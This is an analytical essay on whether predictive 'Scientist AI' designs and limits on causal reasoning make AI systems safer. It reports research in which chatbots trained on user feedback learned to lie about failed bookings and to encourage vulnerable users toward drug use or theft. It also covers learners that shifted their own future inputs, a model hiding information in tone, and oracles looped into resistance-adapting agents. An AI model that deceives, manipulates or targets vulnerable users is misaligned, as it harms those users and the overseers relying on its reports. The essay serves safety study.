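For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues consider a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 misjudged turns in each conversation, for a total of 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If 1% of predictors in a band made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. For C_bad, they argue that nothing in training without a signal about consequences would favor such a rare pattern.

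A sharper version of the bound applies within a single band, where the probability of danger is at most

exp[K(t) + K_μ + log N − dΨ].

The last term makes dangerous predictors rare. It grows with d, roughly the number of questions a predictor can answer, which is enormous. N is the number of patterns of error that could produce the harm. K_μ measures how far the random starting networks are already biased towards dangerous predictors. K(t) measures how well the features that training responds to, such as gradients, happen to pick out the dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues expect K(t) and log N to depend on the number of coordinated mistakes, which is far smaller than d.

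The chatbot calculation's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent, as they acknowledge by calling the figures illustrative. Mistakes in a neural network often share a cause. A predictor that had failed to learn that flattery can worsen delusions might misjudge all 10,000 turns because of that one gap. They answer that such an error would conflict with much of the other evidence and so raise the loss. That is convincing for harms with a large literature. For less familiar harms, an accurate posterior should be uncertain, which should make the guardrail cautious, but the output of a predictor with the gap might not reflect that uncertainty. In the sharper bound, Ψ can collapse if dangerous errors hardly affect the loss.

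R_shell also describes a population that nobody can sample in practice, since a random network almost never has a low loss. In 2025, a commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the LessWrong post that announced the proposal, imagined drawing weights at random until the loss was low and doubted that people would think this safer than ordinary training. But the bound assumes that dangerous networks would be very rare among those found this way. Researchers could refute this assumption by finding many dangerous predictors within one band, though failing to find any would not prove it. Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

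They offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the bound on C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the honest posterior, so it becomes safe if the honest posterior is safe behind the same guardrail. But the honest posterior may not be safe even with the guardrail. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4 would all pass a threshold of 0.5. If the increases add up, they multiply the odds by about 55 and raise a risk of 1 in 1,000 to about 5%.

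Bengio and colleagues exclude the following from the guarantee:

- misuse by people, including anyone who removes the guardrail
- agents built on top of the predictor
- harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power
- hazards that the data don't adequately reveal
- a prior or dataset that somebody has rigged
- hostile queries, and instructions hidden in text
- several predictors interacting with one another

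The designers also have to choose H, and Bengio and colleagues don't offer a method for choosing it well.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

The bank example is a case of *performative prediction*, in which a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. A predictor must account for this influence to be accurate, but doing so seems to lead it to choose the future that is easiest to forecast.

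The Scientist AI treats a published answer as an intervention. Its scaffold queries the predictor for the probability that a bank will fail if the published forecast is q. The predictor should answer 5% if the published forecast is 5%, and 99% if it is 99%. It isn't rewarded for either result, because the training data are fixed before the forecast is published.

Somebody still has to decide which number to publish. Bengio and colleagues ask for a forecast that remains correct after its own effects,

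q = Q(y | x, do(published answer = q)).

For the bank, both 5% and 99% satisfy this condition, and the scaffold may choose between them by an explicit rule, such as taking the safer one. Sometimes no forecast satisfies it. Suppose police patrol a street only if the forecast chance of a burglary is above 50%, and patrols cut the chance from 80% to 10%. Any forecast above 50% is then too high, because it brings out the patrol, while any forecast of 50% or less is too low, because the chance stays at 80%. The scaffold can only minimise the error, here by publishing 50% when the true chance is 80%.

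This reply removes the predictor's reason to cause a bank run, but the scaffold still makes a real choice about the future. Choosing the forecast under which a bank survives is easy to defend, but if two election forecasts would each make themselves true, choosing between them amounts to choosing the winner. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a guardrail could withhold such answers, or that the system could predict as though it had no effect on the world. Fornasiere and colleagues proposed choosing between consistent forecasts without regard to consequences, for instance by taking the one that commits to least about the future. They also described evaluating these "what if you published q" questions accurately as an open problem.

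Another example shows how far consequence-invariance itself can help. Bengio and colleagues imagine a counter that moves one step up or down at a time. If the published forecast of an upward move is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the actual chance of that move, so every forecast in this range is correct. A predictor could therefore drive the counter to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the counter was below +10 and 25% whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this because it has to treat up and down symmetrically, so any pull towards +10 would need an equal pull towards −10.

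The predictor can still pull the counter back to zero, however, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection depends on a harmful outcome having equally likely counterparts it could be swapped with, and it isn't obvious what the counterpart of a bank run would be. The example also concerns a predictor that is itself invariant, but the design requires only that the training be invariant, and a half-trained predictor will usually make lopsided errors.

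### Goals that nobody trained for

Training a network only to make predictions might still produce one that pursues a goal internally. Such a network could predict accurately on almost every question and mislead people only on the few that mattered to its goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that training would never reward the misleading answers and would penalise them as departures from the honest posterior. The predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes a scheme that depends on memory harder to carry out. When it uses the Explainer, it must also support its answer with statements that people can inspect, and the probabilities it assigns to those statements must be consistent with each other. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words, in which case its stated reasons would not reveal everything that influenced its answers.

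Ordinary language models are also first trained on a fixed body of text, with no reward for consequences, yet Bengio and colleagues blame that stage for teaching them human drives. Consequence-invariance therefore can't be enough by itself. Much depends on whether source attribution really leads a model to explain the goals expressed in text instead of imitating them, which is an empirical question that no theorem about training signals settles.

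One critic on LessWrong thought that persistent goals could arise from any mismatch between a predictor's world model and reality. The critic also observed that several world models might fit the data equally well, which would let a superintelligent predictor choose between them for its own reasons. The 2026 design addresses part of this, since the exact posterior removes that choice by giving every model a fixed weight. But a real predictor only approximates the posterior, and if the machine can't calculate it exactly, people can't check the approximation against it.

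Another participant, who defended the direction of the work without endorsing all of Bengio's arguments, replied that the risk depends on the training signal. Training on a company's share price over many years, with constant feedback, would almost certainly produce a powerful agent if it produced anything competent. Training on each answer separately, without regard to its effects, seems much less likely to do so. The critic agreed that the proposals push away from agency but expected all the safeguards to fail at superhuman levels of ability. A third commenter noted that if agency makes a system more capable, a non-agentic one may need more computing power to match it, which could bring agency back.

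The comparison of training signals seems right. It supports the modest conclusion that removing feedback about consequences eliminates the most direct way for a system to develop goals about them, but doesn't rule out less direct ways.

### One loop away from an agent

Even if all of this works and the predictor has no goals, someone can still ask it how likely each available action is to achieve a goal, take the best one, report what happened and ask again. This is the same search as in the harder planning problems, and it needs as much computation when plans are long, but for short plans it takes little code.

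Bengio and colleagues, who support the proposal, warned in 2025 that bad actors could turn the Scientist AI into an unguarded agent in this way. In April 2026 Bengio presented the same step as part of the plan. He told Robert Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that one could ask how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and so "actually just produce a policy out of it". He said he was extending the mathematics to give such an agent the same kind of guarantees. The paper that followed covers only the predictor and leaves agents for later work.

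The LessWrong participants disagreed about what this means for the claim that the predictor is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* includes the complaint that a system trained to classify chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone labels its outputs "moves", even though nothing inside it has changed. Another commenter argued that a system is an agent if people plan to carry out the experiments it suggests. The opposing view was that agency depends on how developers create a system, not on how people later use its answers. A compromise was that a model alone may not be an agent, but the model and its use together are.

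The most useful argument in the exchange moved away from the label. What makes a powerful agent worrying, one participant wrote, is that it selects its outputs to cause certain outcomes even if people try to prevent them. Its outputs therefore have to vary with what people are going to do in response. An oracle chooses its answer by a standard such as truth, which stays the same however people respond. (The participant set aside self-fulfilling prophecies.)

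Suppose a council asks whether a bypass will cut traffic in the town centre, and the evidence supports a probability of 30%. The council will build the road if the answer is above 50%. A truthful predictor answers 30%, while a system that selects its answers to get the road built answers 60%. If the council grows suspicious and raises its threshold to 70%, the truthful predictor still answers 30%, but the other system answers 80%. People can protect themselves from the truthful predictor's mistakes by being more careful, but the other system would adjust its answers to their caution.

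This advantage protects the person asking more than it protects others. If an applicant asks the committee forecaster which letters are most likely to win the grant, a truthful answer identifies the letters that work best on the ten committee members. The forecaster didn't choose its answer to influence the applicant, who can ignore it, but it found the letters by searching for what would influence the committee. Another commenter raised a similar case, in which someone asks an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installs whatever it recommends.

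Even the applicant's protection can disappear when a program both asks the questions and carries out the answers. If somebody blocks the program's first action, the next query includes the block among the facts, and the predictor reports which action would now work best. Each answer is still true, but the sequence of answers adapts to resistance as an agent would. The participant who defended oracles accepted that such a feedback loop could easily create dangerous agency, but thought that asking for a single written plan was much less worrying. Another commenter found this plausible but not certain.

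A guardrail could block harmful actions if it estimates harm well and nobody removes it. Bengio acknowledged to Wiblin that someone could take it out or tell the AI to fend for itself, so he considers international agreements necessary. He now thinks dangerous concentrations of power are probably more likely than an unintended loss of control.

Fornasiere and colleagues hope that another safeguard could make a public version safe: letting users ask only about facts, not about how agents behave. This rule would stop the applicant from asking about the committee. If applied strictly, it would also block one of the researchers' own examples of a useful question, whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, because the answer depends on how people respond to the policy. Many of the most valuable causal questions are about people, so banning them would make the system much less useful than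 banning questions about weapons would.

### What has been built and tested

The case for the Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said that work was under way at LawZero, Bengio's organisation, and that tests of each component were still to come. The later safety paper contains no experiments, and it sets out requirements for source attribution but not a finished method. Bengio and colleagues want to train the predictor from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model, though they think experiments with an adapted model could provide evidence. By April, LawZero had raised about $35 million, but a frontier-scale version would need billions.

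The guardrail is the part closest to practical use, and other researchers have tested the general idea with ordinary language models. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models predict the consequences of each action an AI agent proposed. In one version, the agent could consult the prediction or ignore it. In another, a prediction of bad consequences blocked the action, and the agent had to revise it. The table compares the blocking version with using no predictions.

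| Model | Safety score on office-style digital tasks (0–100) | Household tasks confirmed as completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking made all four agents safer on the digital tasks but only one safer on the household tasks. It also used about six times as many tokens on the digital tasks and three times as many on the household ones. Optional advice had mixed effects and made two of the four agents less safe on the digital tasks.

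Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions to make them wrong and found that some of the safety gains remained. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making an agent stop and reconsider, regardless of whether the prediction is correct. Agents still broke safety rules later in the task even when predictions were verified in a sandbox.

These models had none of the training that the Scientist AI requires, so their failures don't refute it. Its predictor would, however, have to predict further ahead more accurately than they did. The models' safety predictions grew much worse the further ahead they went, and the harms that Bengio and colleagues' bound is meant to cover, such as the slow manipulation of a chatbot's users, build up over many steps.

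## Whether manipulation requires a causal model

The last step of the five-step argument, that limiting causal knowledge would limit the danger, holds only for harms that depend on such knowledge. Some harms do not depend on it, because a system can learn by trial and error to influence people in harmful ways without representing why its behaviour works.

### Influence from one or two numbers

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) produced a very simple form of manipulation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change that an algorithm's outputs cause in the data it later receives. A news recommender causes such a shift if the articles it recommends change what readers like or drive some of them away. It can therefore raise its accuracy by making its audience easier to predict, as well as by getting better at prediction.

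The researchers wrote two "unit tests", tiny problems in which a learner can improve its score either as the designers intend or by changing its own future inputs. In the first, a predictor guesses two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each, and the intended behaviour is to keep guessing it. But if the guess for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on one number and removes all the error on the other a step later.

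In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns a full point more in the next. The learner gets −1/2 per round if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. The researchers set it to count only the current round, so it should defect.

Under ordinary training, both learners almost always did what the designers intended. That changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, learners often ended up cooperating with their future selves or guessing above 0.5. Each learner's own updates still favoured defection, but a learner that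 happened to have been cooperating had a higher score at the comparison, so the method copied it.

The predictor in the first test is two numbers, and the player in the second is one number that sets its chance of defecting. Neither could represent which variables affect which. Population-based training didn't require them to, because it tried many behaviours on the environment and kept those that scored well. Limiting the learners' causal reasoning would therefore not have changed the outcome.

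Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, produced a related result because of a causal mistake. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it also counted only immediate rewards. The learner seldom changed its move, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which pays 0, or defected after defecting, which pays −1/2. Its reward estimate for cooperating was therefore about as high as its estimate for defecting. A learner with the same objective and a correct causal model would have defected.

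Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which, by design, readers grow more interested in whatever topic appears at the top. Readers' interests drifted under both training methods, but with a simple one-layer recommender, they drifted faster and further under population-based training. Greater accuracy alone might cause more drift, so they also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger shifts above 60% accuracy and smaller shifts below it.

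Whether any of this counts as manipulation depends partly on the definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. On this account, a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. Some philosophers require intent for manipulation, and by their standard a learned habit would not qualify, though this makes little difference to a reader whose opinions it has changed.

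### Learning which users to mislead

Language models have learned behaviour that is much easier to recognise as manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with safety training, talk to simulated users. They retrained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then repeated the process several times. The conversations began from 128,000 different prompts in four kinds of setting.

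In one setting, the user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted approval for things like taking drugs or stealing, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

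Most real users would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Background descriptions implied that some users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

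These results show that ordinary feedback can make a model manipulative even when nobody wants it to be. They can't show that manipulation is possible without a causal model, because Llama had already learned a great deal about people from its training text, including how gullible people behave and what pleases them. It may also have been unusually good at predicting these simulated users, since the same Llama model generated their ratings in three of the four settings. Only Krueger and colleagues' much simpler learners provide evidence of influence without causal knowledge.

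The chatbot may not have used much of what it knew. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models a hidden scratchpad to reason in and found some passages consistent with deliberate manipulation. More noticeably, the models wrote excuses for whatever behaviour training had rewarded. This looks more like rationalising a habit than planning to manipulate, although a model's written reasoning may not reliably show how it reaches its answer.

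Targeting vulnerable users requires some knowledge, since no single way of responding gets the best ratings from both groups. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* If two environments call for different actions at the same point, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must store something in memory that distinguishes them. But this doesn't guarantee that an observer could recover from the memory how each environment responds to actions. For that, Yamin and colleagues also need the memory to be sufficient to predict how well each action would serve a range of extra test goals. A chatbot could likewise learn that certain replies tend to get good ratings when a user's description contains certain phrases, without learning why.

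### How little a good habit contains

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows how much a successful habit reveals about the world. It considers an agent that can be in any of n states, chooses among m actions in each, and follows the best fixed rule for a single reward. Learning which rule is best conveys exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

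A recommender that chooses among 20 posts for a user who either is or isn't polarised has 20² = 400 possible rules, since each rule picks one post for each state. Before anyone knows how users respond, swapping the labels on the posts makes no difference, so each rule is equally likely to be the best. Learning which rule is best narrows the possible environments to 1/400 of them, which is log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits, of information. A full description of how the posts affect the user needs 40 probabilities. Stating each to the nearest percentage point would take about 6.6 bits, for a total of about 266 bits.

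So a recommender could exploit polarisation as effectively as possible while its rule contained about 3% of that information. The calculation assumes that every environment is equally likely at the start, or at least that the starting assumptions don't favour any action. It measures only the information in the rule. A recommender might know more, and whoever found the rule might have needed more to find it.

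### What robust behaviour reveals

A habit of this kind fails when conditions change in a way it doesn't cover. Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must know to keep choosing well after *local interventions*, which change one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others. Fixing a variable at some value is a local intervention, and so is adding five degrees to every temperature. The agent knows about the change but gets no chance to retrain.

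The harbour master example shows how an observer can extract causal knowledge from such an agent. Closing the harbour costs her 1 and a storm while it is open costs 4, so she should close when the chance of a storm exceeds 25%. Suppose somebody covers her barometer and tells her that a machine will set the air pressure low with probability q and otherwise prevent any storm. Setting the pressure low causes a storm 70% of the time, so she starts closing when q exceeds 0.25 / 0.7 ≈ 0.357. An observer who knows her costs but nothing about weather can raise q until she closes the harbour, then calculate P(storm | do(pressure = low)) ≈ 0.25 / 0.357 ≈ 0.7.

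The observer finds the other probability from a second lottery, in which the machine sets the pressure either low or normal. She switches when the chance of low pressure is 0.308, so the observer solves 0.308 × 0.7 + 0.692 × x = 0.25 and finds that normal pressure brings a storm 5% of the time. If the machine instead either moves the needle or causes a storm, she switches at the same point whichever way it moves the needle, which shows that the needle has no effect on storms.

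Theorem 1 of Richens and Everitt generalises the method. For almost all decision problems that meet their assumptions, the optimal policies under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that directly or indirectly affect utility. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an intuition for why the result includes indirect causes. To control its utility despite disturbances, an agent has to know how the direct causes of utility affect it, how other variables affect those causes, and so on.

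Theorem 2 covers imperfect agents. If the harbour master tolerates a regret of up to 0.05 units, she may switch at any storm chance between 23.75% and 26.25%. The observer's estimate of the 70% figure could then be anywhere from about 67% to 74%. In general, the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, and the recovered graph may omit weak causal links.

The agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe, and the right action must sometimes depend on the state of the environment. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of another but never its average. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to keep making good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects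 their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms, which is much more than she might need to know if she stayed on one ward.

Both theorems assume an *unmediated* decision, one that doesn't affect utility by changing the environment, so they don't cover manipulation. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that adaptable agents must have learned the causal model even when their actions affect their environment, and extends the method to sequences of decisions. The paper also identifies conditions under which an observer can use one robust agent to recover the full model and derive the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

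### Goals that take many steps

An agent can also reveal what it knows by achieving many different goals in an environment that doesn't change. Richens and colleagues define the *depth* *n* of a goal as the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

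Suppose an observer wants to know how often a reminder persuades a lapsed customer to renew. She gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can take action A first, in which case at most k of the next ten reminders must succeed, or action B first, in which case more than k must succeed. If a reminder works 70% of the time, a competent agent chooses B for every k up to 6 and A from 7 onwards. The switch at k = 7 gives an estimate of 7 in 10, though the agent never states a probability.

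Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ the estimate from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.105, so the estimate must lie between about 0.39 and 0.61. Increasing the depth to 201 halves this bound. The bound is also 0.105 for an agent with a failure rate of 90% on goals up to depth 451, so even a rather unreliable agent must have learned a lot if its goals are long enough. The bound is less informative for rare events. For P = 0.01, the first agent's error could be as large as 0.021, twice the probability itself.

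The result is different for *myopic* agents, which in this theorem pursue only goals that their next action must achieve. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an observer knows an optimal myopic agent's policy, any individual transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1. The observer learns that the chosen action was at least as likely to work as the alternatives, but not whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. This is consistent with the few bits per state that Harwood and colleagues calculate.

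A recommender that optimizes only today's clicks doesn't need a model of how its posts change people, although it may have one. Tests by Krueger and colleagues show that developers can't make a system myopic just by setting it to count only immediate rewards. The learners they tested had that setting, but the training procedure around them selected for longer-term results.

### Agents that are good at only some things

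Real systems do some tasks well and fail completely at others, so assuming a single limit on the failure rate for every goal is demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that a large class of agents cannot meet this assumption at every depth. If an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from only the current state and the goal, then for any limit below 100%, its failure rate will exceed that limit on some sufficiently deep goal.

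Competence and knowledge remain connected, however. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, yet the researchers could still reconstruct the environment from its choices with a low average error. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires low regret only on average.

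Nayebi's proof starts from a single bet. Suppose an agent must choose between two options that succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If it chooses the worse one with probability w, its chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.6w, a relative loss of 0.75w. An agent with a relative loss of 3% therefore chooses wrongly 4% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent with the same loss chooses wrongly about three-quarters of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore have learned the large differences its tasks test for, but it need not have learned small differences or those that no task tests.

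Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, and proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that an agent can't avoid learning about its environment this way if its failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. Nayebi covers agents that can't observe the full state of their environment, and proves that good performance then requires a memory that works somewhat like a set of beliefs.

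Lu and colleagues examine one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that isolate a particular transition, its policy determines that probability to within

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.043, less than half the earlier bound. The agent may be badly wrong about everything else. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. An agent that plans competently with the actions available to it must have an accurate model of their effects, but the result doesn't extend to actions it can't take. For example, a system that influences a committee only through letters may not know what a phone call would do.

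All these models describe only the effects of the agent's own actions, which is less than a full causal model describes. Richens and colleagues point out that if two things change at the same time, you usually can't tell from even a perfect model of this kind which one affects the other. Suppose a message changes both a user's mood and her opinion. An agent can plan with the message as long as its effects stay the same. But if something else starts to improve people's moods, the agent needs to know whether opinion depends on mood. So coping with a changed environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

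### Habits, scripts and schemes

The answer therefore depends on the type of harm. A system can learn a manipulative habit directly, without an explicit causal model, if training rewards it often enough. The benefits can even be delayed, as those of cooperation were for the learners in the prisoner's dilemma, provided the training procedure compares results after the benefits arrive. Such habits may be enough to produce flattery, false reassurance and content that keeps people clicking.

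A system can also copy manipulation from its training text, as Carroll and colleagues note. A chatbot that repeats the steps of a known confidence trick doesn't have to understand why they work if its victim reacts like the ones in the text. The theorems don't cover this case, because they are about agents that do well across many goals or changes, and a single successful scheme is weak evidence that an agent can do this.

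A system that can manipulate unfamiliar people towards any goal it is given, over many steps, and adjust when they become suspicious can't rely on having practised each case. If it succeeds reliably over a wide enough range, the theorems imply that its policy contains an accurate model of the effects of its actions. If it also copes with changes in how people respond, they imply that its policy contains a fuller causal model.

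Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it for planning. A table listing the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, and an agent could use it just by looking up the action. Such a table would soon be impossibly large, since Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A real system that handles many deep goals must therefore work out at least some answers as it goes, though not necessarily by searching through predicted outcomes.

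One way to tell a habit from something more flexible is to change what an action does and see whether the behaviour changes too. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition of agents along these lines, as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. Suppose the booking chatbot has learned to lie about failed bookings, and someone tells it that users can now see the error messages. If it keeps telling the same lie until it is trained further, the lie is probably a habit. If it stops at once or finds a better lie, it is using information about why the lie worked.

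## Whether limiting causal reasoning would make AI systems safer

A *causal ceiling* is a deliberate limit on how well a system can represent or reason about causes. If flexible manipulation requires an accurate model of how people respond, developers could in principle prevent it by keeping a system from acquiring that model. A ceiling would be much less effective against manipulative habits, which a system can learn by trial and error without such a model. Its effect on flexible manipulation would depend on what developers limit.

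### Four kinds of ceiling

One option is to withhold data about interventions. A system trained only on records of what occurred together would lack much causal knowledge. This is feasible for a system that learns from weather readings or sales receipts, but hardly feasible for a language model, because human writing is full of descriptions of interventions, including clinical trials, recipes, and novels in which one character flatters another into lending him money.

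A system that can act also produces its own data about interventions. Suppose the recommender from the earlier examples starts with no data on how its two posts affect users. The polarising post earns only 0.06 more clicks per user, but if the recommender shows each post to about 700 randomly chosen users and counts their clicks, there is a 95% chance that the polarising post receives more.

Developers could instead remove only a model's knowledge of a single domain, such as how diseases spread or how people are persuaded. Some have tried this with large models.

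Designers could also restrict which variables a model represents. They could leave political opinion out of the recommender's inputs, but a user's click history reveals much of the same information. In the MONA experiment, a language model conveyed an applicant's nationality through the tone of a summary that was supposed to leave it out. And nobody has a list of the variables in a large neural network from which to delete one.

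The last option is to stop training once a model reaches a certain score on tests of causal reasoning. This would limit causal reasoning in general rather than knowledge of one subject, and it requires a test on which more dangerous models score higher.

### What filtering has achieved

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tried to limit the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. It removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) gives the predecessor's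 score as 33%.

The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's gain over its predecessor. The small loss is not very surprising, because to exploit a program, a hacker has to work out what it will do when given unusual input, and a good programmer needs the same skill to fix it. Moonshot also said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

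Filtering worked much better in a narrower domain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two listed keywords. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. This two-step filter used less than 1% as much computation as the training itself.

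O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless by itself. When a model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the most the researchers tried. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model typically fail within several hundred steps.

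Yet the filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they gave the models the abstracts, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. A technique called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of certain topics, made it harder for the models to use the abstracts. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts.

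The filter had removed facts but not the ability to reason from them. A committee forecaster trained without material on persuasion could still look up the research, read ten years of minutes and use ordinary statistical software to estimate which arguments had changed members' votes. It would need some understanding of causation to choose the right analysis, but general training and textbooks both supply that.

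O'Brien and colleagues point out that when a search tool can find harmful information, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model adds little. This is a fair reply for facts that people can look up, but it is less convincing for persuasion, where much of the model's contribution would be applying general findings to a particular person.

Persuasion is also harder to filter. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. Knowledge of how people respond to flattery, fear or a friend's example is spread across fiction, advice columns and office emails, so a filter strict enough to remove it would also remove most text about people.

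Teaching a model falsehoods did not solve the problem either. The researchers had another language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and added these false versions to the last stage of training. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

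### AI without models of people

In a 2019 essay, Kumar and Garrabrant argued for more research on a much broader limit, under which advanced AI systems would not model people at all. They were mainly concerned with models of what people prefer or approve of. One of their arguments was about checking a system's work.

Suppose a city asks an AI system to design its public transport, and experts review the designs. In this example, with invented figures, half of the designs are good, and the experts approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. About 82% of the approved designs are therefore good. Suppose instead that the system has learned what the experts find convincing, so that they approve 80% of its bad designs. Then only 53% of the approved designs are good. The experts' approval is weaker evidence in the second case because the system has used its knowledge of them to shape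 the designs they see.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about implementation mistakes. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write, so a small error could turn a system that understands people into one that manipulates them. Their example is an objective with its sign accidentally reversed, which would be bad in any system but worse in one whose objective refers to human preferences than in one that solves puzzles.

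Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a system that knows nothing about people can't design public transport well, and that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them. If engineers keep rejecting designs and adjusting the system until something passes review, they also select for designs that fool them, although Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker.

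Their essay recommends deciding early whether a system will model people. They suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop such models than one trained on human text and video. Today's leading systems all learn from human text, so the proposal now makes most sense for separate, specialised systems, such as a protein-design program, which has little need to model people.

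### A score at which to stop

A typical test of causal reasoning describes a small system in words and asks what one observation suggests about another, what an intervention would do, or what would have happened otherwise. A language model may answer a question about barometers correctly because the example appears in many textbooks. Testers can prevent this by inventing unfamiliar variables, but then they are mostly measuring formal skill with causal graphs. That skill is different from the practical ability to influence people, since many good salespeople would do badly on such a test and many statisticians would be poor at sales.

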